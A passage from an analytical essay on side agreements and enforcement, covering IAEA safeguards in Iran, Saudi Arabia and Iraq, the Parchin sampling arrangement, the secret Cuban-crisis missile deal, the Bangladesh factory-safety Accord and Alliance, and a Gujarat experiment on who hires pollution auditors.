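The European Commission's *UK/EURATOM/IAEA Agreement* (1979) explains that subsidiary arrangements specify "in detail how the procedures laid down in the agreement" work in practice. For a fuel plant, these arrangements might cover which rooms inspectors enter, how often they visit and which records they see.

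These details can change when a state must report a new nuclear plant, as they did for Iran, while the public promise in its safeguards agreement stays the same. Under the IAEA's original rule, a state had to describe a new plant to the agency at least 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, which required it to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old rule, and the agency replied that Iran could not make that change alone. Two years later Iran disclosed an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow and argued that it had done so earlier than the old rule required.

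### Saudi Arabia's exemption

The small quantities protocol is for countries with very little nuclear material. Under the original version, a country could hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium and about a kilogram of plutonium, as long as it had no nuclear material in a reactor or other facility. Regular inspections would be wasteful in a country with nothing to inspect, but each country judged for itself whether it was under the limits, and the agency had no routine way to check.

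The IAEA's board revised the protocol in 2005 to restore inspections and some reporting, but countries that already had the original version could keep it until they agreed to a change. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, calls these protocols a "weakness" in the system. The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities* reported in 2023 that dozens of states still had one.

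Saudi Arabia signed the original version shortly before the 2005 revision. Its energy minister announced in September 2023 that the kingdom would give up the protocol, and Saudi Arabia formally requested the change in July 2024, according to VOA (2024). The change took effect on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2024).

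| | Saudi Arabia before | Saudi Arabia after | What the Additional Protocol would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to make nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No change |
| Regular accounts of nuclear material | Mostly suspended | Required | Information on research, mines and equipment manufacturing |
| Routine inspections | Suspended | At declared sites | No change |
| Access elsewhere | None | Only through a rarely used special inspection | Short-notice visits to a much wider range of places |

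Someone who read only the basic promise would have seen no difference between the two dates. The contrast with Iran was even greater. Iran had made the same basic promise as Saudi Arabia, but in 2020 it was also applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors had far more access there.

Saudi Arabia gave up the exemption partly for practical reasons. The Washington Institute noted that a small research reactor in Riyadh was close to starting up. The kingdom could not have fueled it and kept the exemption. UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025) also links the change to the country's plans for nuclear energy. The change did not include the Additional Protocol, so inspectors gained access mainly to what Saudi Arabia declares.

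### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq showed how little inspections of declared material could reveal. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, some in other buildings in the same complex.

The inspectors did what their agreement required. Under the safeguards model, they verified nuclear material at "certain strategic points", as an IAEA conference paper puts it, and the hidden work took place elsewhere. In the deterrence formula, more frequent visits to the declared reactors would have raised the chance of detecting stolen reactor fuel but hardly changed the chance of detecting a separate programme. Inspectors uncovered that programme only with the wider powers they had after the 1991 Gulf War.

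The agency already had the right to request a special inspection of an undeclared place. It requested one in North Korea in 1993, after chemical analysis suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

According to the IAEA, such cases showed that inspectors also had to look for undeclared material and activities. The agency could make some improvements under the existing agreements, but others required new legal authority, so its board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it provides a much fuller declaration, and inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice or less. They can also collect dust and soil samples, which can contain traces of uranium even after a laboratory has removed its equipment.

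By 2015 the IAEA was applying the protocol in more than 120 countries. States can choose whether to adopt it, so a government planning a secret programme has good reason to decline. The chemical convention has the same selection effect. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but stopped both times during disputes with Western governments.

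### The separate arrangement for Parchin

The agency's most controversial side agreement concerned Parchin, an Iranian military complex. Agency inspectors suspected that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 for explosives tests useful in designing a nuclear weapon. They asked to visit in February 2012 but did not get in until September 2015.

On 14 July 2015, Iran and six world powers concluded a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The same day, Iran and the IAEA signed a public "Road-map" for resolving old questions about weapons work. It mentioned "another separate arrangement regarding the issue of Parchin" but did not give that arrangement's terms.

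In August 2015 the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of that arrangement, *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin*. Under this draft, Iran would supply photographs, videos and nine environmental samples, seven from inside one building and two from outside the complex. Iran would use its own equipment, authenticated by the IAEA, and the IAEA's containers and seals. The head of the IAEA would then visit "as a courtesy by Iran".

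AP's reporter was allowed to transcribe the document but not keep a copy. Two anonymous officials said it matched the final version. A former Los Alamos scientist writing for War on the Rocks was sceptical because the text lacked a sampling plan and other things such an agreement should contain. It also called the country the "Islamic State of Iran" instead of the Islamic Republic. But the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin* points out that the IAEA did not dispute the draft's authenticity. What happened in September also closely matched the draft. The text was probably genuine but left out much of the procedure.

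### Who held the swabs

IAEA director general Yukiya Amano confirmed that Iranians had wiped the surfaces to collect the samples. In *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* (Amano, 2015), he said this happened "under our responsibility and monitoring" and the agency could confirm the samples were authentic.

Accounts differed on where the inspectors were during the sampling and whether they supervised it. Murphy and Nasralla's *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* reports that Western diplomats had told Reuters that IAEA experts at Parchin would oversee the work. *Iran reiterates IAEA not involved in Parchin sampling* reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency denied any supervision and said "we have taken the samples by ourselves". The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* concluded that the inspectors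 had directed the sampling but had not been physically present.

The institute's account is the most plausible, because it fits the monitoring described by Tero Varjoranta, the agency's head of safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015) reports that this monitoring included video and still cameras, GPS tracking and agreed sampling locations. Because the public could not read the arrangement, Amano could call this supervision while the ambassador could tell Iranians that no inspector had watched the work at a military site.

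Varjoranta said the agency had let inspected countries collect their own samples more than 40 times. Olli Heinonen, who had held Varjoranta's job, objected that he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had done so. The figure does not address this objection unless some of those cases involved similar suspicions. Cameras can show that a technician wiped the agreed surface, but an inspector in the room might notice something unexpected and ask for another sample.

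Members of the US Congress also objected to judging the wider nuclear deal without seeing the arrangement. Amano replied that he had a legal duty to keep it confidential, as he did for "hundreds of such arrangements" with other countries (*Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*). After meeting senators, he called this confidentiality essential to the safeguards system (*IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano’s Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators*, 2015). Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna has argued that inspections work well only if countries trust the agency to protect what it learns.

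The United States makes similar arrangements for its own sites. An American regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Subsidiary arrangements*, allows a site's operator to ask the government to negotiate special procedures with the IAEA for "managed access", which lets inspectors in while protecting sensitive information.

Amano was right that confidentiality is normal, but that did not settle whether the sampling procedure was normal. It is also hard to see why the procedure had to stay secret. Unlike a plan of Parchin, the fact that an Iranian technician would hold the swab could not help anyone spy on the site or bomb it. Varjoranta explained most of the safeguards in September with no obvious harm. If the agency and Iran had agreed to explain them in July, critics could have argued about the actual procedure instead of a partial leak.

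### What the samples showed

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, published in December 2015, contradicted Iran's account of the building. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained no explosive compounds or precursors that would have indicated long-term storage. New satellite images supported earlier evidence that a large cylinder had stood at the site in 2000. The laboratory also found two apparently processed particles of natural uranium, too few to show a connection with nuclear material.

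The chamber was no longer there when Amano visited. Since the agency's request in 2012, Iran had altered the main building, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area. The IAEA concluded that this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

The results are some evidence that Iran did not control the sampling completely. If Iranian technicians had been free to tamper with the swabs, they could have added traces that supported the storage story. But Iran might also have left the swabs alone because it was confident that it had removed anything worse. The delay of more than three and a half years probably harmed the investigation more than the choice of who took the samples.

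The agency concluded more broadly that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities later. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills, and it had no credible signs of such work after 2009. The board closed its investigation of the old questions on 15 December, although Iran still denied having had a weapons programme.

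### Iran after the 2025 strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into the affected sites since. The strikes badly damaged or destroyed Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but nobody outside Iran can say what happened to its enriched uranium. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors would normally check such material every month.

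Inspections seemed likely to resume in June 2026. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran again in February, and the warring sides then signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By October he was telling the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

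In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks, but reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to meet its safeguards obligations once legal and practical conditions allowed. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections under threat or attack while the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV.

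Iran has reason to worry about what an attacker could do with an inspection report. But inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power station in September 2026, the only place they inspected that quarter, so the danger does not explain its complete refusal to discuss access elsewhere. The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed just before the 2025 strikes. Inspectors have never visited it and do not know exactly where it is.

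Iran's safeguards agreement is still in force, but the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot make Iran admit inspectors. The agency can at least tell other governments precisely which checks it has missed and, because it has earlier counts, how much uranium it can no longer account for. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, there would be no earlier counts to use for comparison.

### The secret promise about missiles in Turkey

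A side agreement can also help a public settlement succeed. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. In the public settlement, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, removed them and President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, conveyed the promise to remove the missiles from Turkey to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on the evening of 27 October. According to Dobrynin's cable, published by the National Security Archive, Kennedy said that the removal would take four or five months and that the president could not say anything about it publicly. The missiles were there under a NATO decision, he said, and announcing their removal at that point would "seriously tear apart NATO".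 The president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later wrote that any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void".

Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. Robert Kennedy returned the letter and told Dobrynin that the United States would keep its word, but that such a document could cause "irreparable harm" to his own political career, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). The Soviet Union therefore had no written or public promise to cite and no court to appeal to.

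The United States still carried out the promise. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, almost six months after the meeting (National Security Archive, 2023). Turkey's generals were reluctant to lose the missiles, so the United States promised them more military aid and sent a Polaris missile submarine to Izmir. It also removed its Jupiters from Italy to make the withdrawal from Turkey less conspicuous, although Robert Kennedy had not mentioned Italy to Dobrynin. The American air force dismantled the missiles without its leaders knowing about the deal.

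This promise was easier to enforce than it looked. The Soviet Union could check whether the missiles were still in Turkey and, if they were, damage the Kennedys by revealing the deal. Disclosure would also have ended the arrangement, so Khrushchev had a reason to wait while the Americans were making progress. The Jupiters were obsolete, so the United States gave up relatively little by removing them.

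It is harder to tell how much the promise contributed to the settlement. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argue that combining pressure with a concession worked where threats alone might have failed. But Khrushchev may have decided to withdraw before Dobrynin's cable reached him. Even if he had, the promise gave him a reason to keep to the settlement in the following months.

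The secrecy harmed people outside the deal. Kennedy lied about the trade to the former presidents Eisenhower and Truman, and helped a magazine portray his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, as weak for suggesting such a trade. Turkey gave up weapons it saw as a sign of American protection without knowing about the bargain. The public was told that Khrushchev had backed down without a trade, which made threats look more effective than they had been. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's former speechwriter, admitted only in 1989 that he had cut the deal from Robert Kennedy's published diary.

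### What an outsider can infer from a side agreement

The promise about Turkey added to the public settlement, and the government that wanted it knew the terms and could check the result. In the example of the two cities, Birchwick's confidential letter instead exempted the intelligence unit from a promise meant to protect residents, who did not know about the exemption and could not object. Secrecy is much more dangerous when a side agreement removes protection from people who cannot read it, particularly if everyone who can read it benefits.

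The Parchin arrangement is harder to classify because it gave the agency access to samples it had been unable to get for years, but on terms that made the check weaker than an ordinary inspection. Other governments relied on the result but could not judge the terms for themselves. Iran might have refused any sampling if the terms had been public, though diplomats reported only that it insisted on the sampling procedure, not that publishing the terms would have ended the talks.

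Someone who knows only that a side agreement exists cannot tell whether it is routine or contains a serious concession. How suspicious they should be depends on how common side agreements are among sound arrangements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a government has secretly obtained a serious concession, and that every such concession involves a side agreement. If 95 per cent of sound arrangements also have one, discovering a side agreement raises the chance only to about 10.5 per cent. If just 10 per cent do, the chance rises to about 53 per cent. IAEA safeguards are much closer to the first case because confidential arrangements are routine.

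An outsider can learn more by finding out who has read the side agreement and whether a bad agreement would harm any of them. Published results also help. The Road-map required Amano to report to the IAEA's board by 15 December 2015. Because the board released his report, people who had never seen the Parchin arrangement could read that the samples did not support Iran's account.

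## After Rana Plaza: two factory-safety agreements in Bangladesh

Clothing brands that buy from Bangladesh provide a closer comparison than the arms control treaties do. In 2013, two groups of these brands made nearly the same promise about factory safety there within three months of each other, but only one group gave trade unions a way to enforce it.

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Forty brands and retailers then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015 the Accord had 220 brands, many of them European. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* reports that several American retailers refused to join because unions took part and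 because the agreement exposed buyers to binding arbitration. These retailers instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target.

The Accord's stated goal was to free garment workers from the fear of fires, collapsing buildings and other accidents that reasonable precautions could prevent. Members of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety called workers' safety "paramount" and promised to buy from factories that ensured a safe working environment. The inspection standards were also largely the same. The Alliance harmonised its standard with guidelines that a Bangladeshi engineering university had written for the country's national safety plan, and the Accord committed its signatories to align their work with the same plan.

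### The founding texts compared

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is seven pages long. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement* is more than twice as long and in some respects more detailed, but it gives outsiders much less power.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Up to three union and three company seats, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO) | A board whose make-up is left to the bylaws; only businesses can be members |
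| Who can bring a claim against a brand | Any party, including the unions | No outsider; members also waive claims against each other |
| Where a claim goes | The committee, then binding arbitration | Procedures in the bylaws |
| Inspection reports | Public within six weeks | Open to members within five weeks; a monthly public list of factories, problems and progress |
| Paying for repairs | Brands must agree terms that make repairs affordable | Some members offer loans |
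| Largest yearly fee | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Leaving early | No exit clause | A fee, unless the company stops buying from Bangladesh |

The Accord's committee hired a chief inspector who could not also work for a company, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. Alliance members chose inspectors from an approved list, and letting a company pick its own inspector can affect what the inspector finds. Both programmes kept secret which brand bought from which factory.

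Neither agreement requires brands to pay for factory repairs. Under Article 22 of the Accord, brands had to negotiate prices or other terms that made it "financially feasible" for their main suppliers to make the repairs. They could also lend money or pay for the work directly. This duty was vague, but the unions could accuse a brand of breaching it. Some Alliance members offered factories cheap loans on terms the members set themselves, and the Alliance agreement states that lending is not a condition of membership.

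The Alliance was stricter than the Accord about members leaving. A retailer that imported more than $250 million of clothing a year owed $5 million over five years, $2 million of it in the first year. If it left after that year, it had to pay the other $3 million at once. From the second anniversary, the exit fee fell to one year's contribution, or $1 million. But a member that stopped buying from Bangladesh altogether could leave without paying the fee, even though this kind of departure harmed garment workers most. The Accord discouraged this by requiring brands to maintain orders from their main suppliers for two years, as long as the business was commercially viable.

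Some of the gaps narrowed later. The Accord had always required brands to make their suppliers respect workers' right to refuse work they reasonably believed was unsafe. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety added a similar right in its *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014), but only for "an imminent and serious danger" to the worker's life. A worker who saw a blocked fire exit could refuse to enter under the Accord's wording, but under the Alliance's wording a manager could argue that the danger was not imminent because there was no fire.

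Both programmes have been called legally binding. *The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety*, a profile by J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments, uses the phrase for the Alliance. This is partly right, because the members signed a contract under New York law that bound them to pay fees, and the Alliance, a separate corporation, could presumably have claimed any that went unpaid. But the contract gave third parties no rights, and each member gave up any claim against the others. The promise to workers was therefore close to nominal, because only the companies' own organisation could act on a breach.

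### Two brands before the tribunal

In 2016, the two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used their right to bring claims. They accused two brands of failing to make their suppliers complete repairs by the mandatory deadlines and of failing to make those repairs affordable.

Each charge first had to go to the Accord's steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), a company representative and a union representative investigated each charge together. In one case, the two investigators agreed that the brand had lacked a systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016, but they could not agree on a recommendation. The committee's three company members then found that the charge had no merit, while its three union members found that it did. The committee could not reach a decision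 on the other charge either.

Article 5 of the Accord lets a party appeal "the decision" of the committee to arbitration. The brands argued that a tied committee had made no decision, so the unions had nothing to appeal. If the tribunal had accepted this, the company members could have protected any brand from arbitration by voting together. The three arbitrators rejected the argument in September 2017. They found that the committee had investigated the charges, discussed them and recorded an outcome in writing, and that Article 5 required nothing more. They reasoned that the committee's 21-day limit suggests the drafters did not expect a long written judgment.

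The unions wanted the brands to put the cost of repairs into escrow, an account held by a third party, and to give workers extra pay for working in dangerous buildings. Both remedies would have gone to the workers the Accord was meant to protect, not to the unions that sued.

The tribunal never ruled on whether the two brands had broken the agreement. Both denied it and settled before a hearing planned for March 2018, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The tribunal closed the cases in July 2018, after the brands had met the terms of their settlements (Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018)).

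IndustriALL put the value of one settlement at $2.3 million. The brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions in supply chains. The repair money comes to a little over $13,000 per factory at most, which would cover little of the work in a building that needed new columns. But the total settlement was more than four times the largest annual fee a brand could owe under the Accord, large enough for other signatories to notice.

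The public does not know which brands these were. The unions wanted to publish their names and most of the case documents, while the brands wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret. The tribunal allowed the court to publish redacted orders but not the names, partly because the Accord protected information about individual brands. Shoppers learned that unions had accused two of more than 200 companies, but could not tell which two to avoid.

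The arbitration clause was also fragile. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) points out that it did not specify where a case would be heard, which country's law applied, or who would appoint the presiding arbitrator if the two sides disagreed, which they did. The brands suggested that these gaps might make the clause unworkable, but agreed to standard rules for these disputes only. A more obstructive company could have spent many months fighting over procedure. According to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, the unions also had free legal help from the law firm Covington & Burling. They might have struggled to bring the cases without it. When the signatories renewed the Accord in 2018, they filled the gaps by specifying the rules, Dutch law and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague.

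If a brand had refused to pay an arbitration award, the unions could have asked a court in the brand's home country to enforce it. The Accord provides for this and refers to the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. The unions therefore did not need to go through Bangladeshi courts to act against a company based in, say, Sweden.

Nobody could have brought the same cases against an Alliance member. Unions could not join the Alliance, and its agreement gave them no rights and did not provide for an arbitrator. One member, such as Walmart, could not have sued another, such as Gap, for neglecting dangerous factories. Members' duties were also weaker, because each was responsible for "developing its own approach" to suppliers that inspectors considered at risk.

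### Repairs and suspensions

If arbitration made brands take repairs more seriously, the Accord's factories should have improved faster. The published totals do not show this:

- **November 2017:** The Accord covered more than 1,600 factories and had completed 80 per cent of repairs, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. The Alliance covered 785 factories (FashionUnited's *Bangladesh*) and reported 85 per cent (Alchempro's *Alliance claims improved factory safety in Bangladesh* (2017)).
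- **Later totals:** The Alliance reported 93 per cent in its final report in 2018, including 90 per cent of the repairs most critical to saving lives, as Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* notes. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, gave a figure of 89 per cent for the Accord after its 2018 renewal.

The Alliance also cut off suppliers. Its founding text left that choice to each member, but in practice all 29 members stopped buying from a factory that failed to comply. Boudreau counts 179 suspensions over the programme's life, and New Age's *Alliance announces end of its tenure* (2018) gives 178. Practice here was stricter than the written commitment, the opposite of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

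The totals do not allow a fair comparison, though. The Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017) gives a figure of 77 per cent for May 2017, but this counts repairs "reported or verified as fixed", so it includes some that factories had reported but the Accord had not verified. A percentage of repairs also counts a missing exit sign the same as a cracked column unless the programme weights them.

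The two programmes also shared suppliers. The Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016) lists 274 factories that made clothes for brands in both groups, a large share of the fewer than 800 factories the Alliance covered. The Alliance had inspected these shared factories, but the Accord monitored their repairs with its own follow-up visits. The Alliance could therefore benefit from repairs the Accord had pushed through, and the Accord could benefit from inspections the Alliance had paid for.

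This overlap complicated a public argument in 2016. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety overstates progress* described the Alliance as "corporate-controlled" and said it should publish accurate details of each repair. The Alliance's reply, *Alliance Continues To Improve Safety in Bangladesh Garment Industry* (2016), said that the factories its critics had singled out also supplied Accord brands. That is a reasonable answer to a claim that the Alliance did worse than the Accord, but it does not answer the complaint about disclosure.

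Both programmes probably did much better than the government, which oversaw most of the remaining exporters. From July 2013, Bangladeshi law required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee of workers and managers. By mid-2017, only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government supervision had formed one, according to J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*. But joining a private programme did not guarantee compliance. In mid-2016, three years into the Alliance, only 20 per cent of the Alliance suppliers that Boudreau later studied had complied with the committee requirement.

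### A randomised trial inside the Alliance

The Alliance then began to enforce the committee law, and Boudreau used the rollout to run an experiment. As each batch of factories became eligible during 2017, she randomly assigned about half to start immediately and the rest to wait. The programme group had 41 factories and the comparison group had 43, together employing nearly 92,000 people. The factories did not know they were in different groups, because the Alliance normally introduced its programmes in stages.

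In the enforcement programme, two workers and two managers from each committee received two days of training and drew up a plan of the activities the law required. For the next six months, the factory had to send the Alliance evidence of each activity within two or three days. The Alliance checked the evidence by phone, email and site visits, some unannounced. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension.

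Boudreau's team spent a full day at each factory before the programme, and again after about five months and about ten months. They interviewed workers and managers, checked documents and inspected the production floor.

At the second visit, factories in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on an index of compliance with the law. If scores followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle to about the 59th percentile. The difference was much larger for risk assessments, which were one part of the index. In the programme, 56 per cent of factories had carried out at least one, against 15 per cent of the others. The law required an assessment every quarter, but 44 per cent of factories in the programme had not done any.

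The effect on safety was smaller, at 0.16 standard deviations on an index that included a floor inspection and progress on building repairs. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16 per cent. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly because of minor injuries. Boudreau had expected that a stronger committee might make workers more willing to report injuries, so she relied mainly on measures that changes in reporting could not easily distort.

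She found no harm to wages or employment, and could rule out a fall in productivity of more than about 3 per cent. But workers' reported job satisfaction dropped at first, mainly in badly managed factories, where compliance and safety did not improve. J-PAL suggests the programme may have raised expectations that managers in those factories could not meet.

Five months later, the factories were still complying better than the comparison group even though the close monitoring had ended, but the gap in safety was no longer statistically significant. J-PAL thinks the comparison factories had probably begun improving their own committees in preparation for their turn, which would mean that the prospect of enforcement had some effect before enforcement began.

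The Alliance helped pay for the research but had no right to review or block the paper. A more serious limit is that no worker at these factories died during the trial, so it cannot show whether stronger committees prevent deaths. Boudreau also studied only factories that already had properly elected worker representatives and a safety committee at least on paper.

The trial is good evidence that a programme without union arbitration can change what happens in a factory. But it tested a supplier's promise to the Alliance to run a safety committee, which the Alliance could check and enforce by taking away the supplier's orders. Nobody outside the Alliance could hold its brands to their public promise to make their suppliers safer. The unions' cases against the two Accord brands concerned that kind of promise, so the trial does not show that arbitration was unnecessary.

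### The case for the Alliance

Defenders of the Alliance can point out that its members did much of what they had promised. They raised money, inspected factories, suspended suppliers and reported finishing 93 per cent of repairs in about five years. The largest members paid up to twice as much in fees as any company owed under the Accord. According to Just Style, more than 1.5 million workers had access to the Alliance's confidential helpline by the time it ended.

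These companies also might well not have signed the Accord if the Alliance had not existed. According to a history by the Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap had helped draft a forerunner of the Accord but refused to sign it in October 2012, six months before Rana Plaza collapsed. It chose to run its own programme instead. If companies like Gap would otherwise have worked alone, the Alliance gave hundreds of factories a common standard and a shared threat of suspension that they might not have had. Helfer makes the same argument about states and flexible treaties.

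But the same history makes it hard to credit either programme's results to its legal form. Companies chose which agreement to sign, and those most worried about union claims chose the Alliance, which ruled them out. Accord brands might therefore have been more willing to pay for repairs even without an arbitration clause. Alliance suppliers were also larger, averaging about 1,800 workers in late 2017, compared with fewer than 1,600 for Accord suppliers, and a larger factory may find it easier to borrow for a sprinkler system.

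A better test would compare how individual brands treated similar suppliers, but outsiders cannot do this because both programmes kept the links between brands and factories confidential. The strongest evidence that the Accord's legal form mattered is therefore that two brands settled and agreed to pay for repairs after a tribunal had taken the case, even though they denied any breach. There is no comparable evidence that the Accord's factories as a whole became safer faster than the other programme's.

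The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as its members had planned. Boudreau reports that 22 of the 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon, which had similar tasks and was still operating in mid-2023. The other seven could stop without breaking a promise because their commitment had expired.

### The local council and the International Accord

The original Accord also ran for five years, but its signatories renewed it in 2018 and planned to hand inspections to a national body. They could not set the timetable for the handover alone. Just Style reported that in 2019 the Accord had to reach an agreement with the factory owners' association to keep working in Bangladesh for another 281 days. The Accord was enforceable against brands in European courts, but its inspectors needed local permission to operate.

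In June 2020 the new RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the inspections. Unions, brands and the garment industry all sit on its board, and it operates by their "mutual consent", according to the Bangladesh agreement published by the International Accord (2023). Factory owners, who had no seat on the original Accord's steering committee, now help govern the body that inspects them. They may cooperate more readily with a council they helped set up, but they also have more opportunity to slow it down.

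The brands' promises to the unions continue in a separate, legally binding agreement, the International Accord, which took effect on 1 September 2021. Six months later it covered 1,392 factories in Bangladesh, and the organisation still published a list of suppliers that signatories could not use because those suppliers had failed to make workplaces safe (International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2022)). In December 2022 the signatories agreed to start a similar programme in Pakistan, according to the International Accord.

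The latest figures come from the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). On 30 June 2026 the council covered 1,773 factories, where inspectors had found 156,325 hazards since the programme began. They had verified 81 per cent of these hazards as corrected. The figure rises to 88 per cent if it includes repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet checked.

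The gap between the repairs factories report and those inspectors confirm is much wider for boilers, where follow-up inspections began only recently. Factories say they have dealt with 73 per cent of the problems, but inspectors have confirmed repairs for 13 per cent. Inspectors may not have checked the rest yet, so the gap does not show that factories are lying.

Progress also varies a lot by type of hazard. Inspectors had verified 92 per cent of electrical repairs but only 69 per cent of fire safety repairs. Within fire safety, they had verified 55 per cent of repairs to alarm and detection systems and 52 per cent of those to sprinklers and other suppression systems. These figures are not directly comparable with the 89 per cent reported for the Accord several years earlier, because the list of hazards keeps growing and the Accord's committee changed the counting method in January 2026.

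The International Accord reached 300 signatory brands and retailers in September 2026, the most it has ever had, according to *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord* (Lawler, 2026).

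## Factory codes and pollution audits: how the choice of auditor changes the findings

In Bangladesh, the Accord hired its own chief inspector, while each Alliance member picked inspectors from an approved list. The two programmes differed in so many other ways that nobody can tell how much the choice of inspector affected the findings. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat came much closer to an answer, because they changed how factories got their auditors and kept the pollution limits the same.

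### Who hired the auditor in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the scheme had sensible safeguards, since an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

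Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although the work cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200, a price at which the auditor was probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The researchers studied 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 233 of them to new audit terms.

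| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a flat $900 in the first year |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely | A second team, which repeats 20 per cent of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors from the second year |

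The second team came from independent engineering colleges. It arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot. Near the end of the experiment, it also visited some plants with ordinary audits, whose auditors did not know anyone would check their work.

At those plants, 7 per cent of the auditors' readings for soot and dust exceeded the legal limit, compared with 59 per cent of the second team's. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just under the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under ordinary audits falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5 per cent under the reformed audits.

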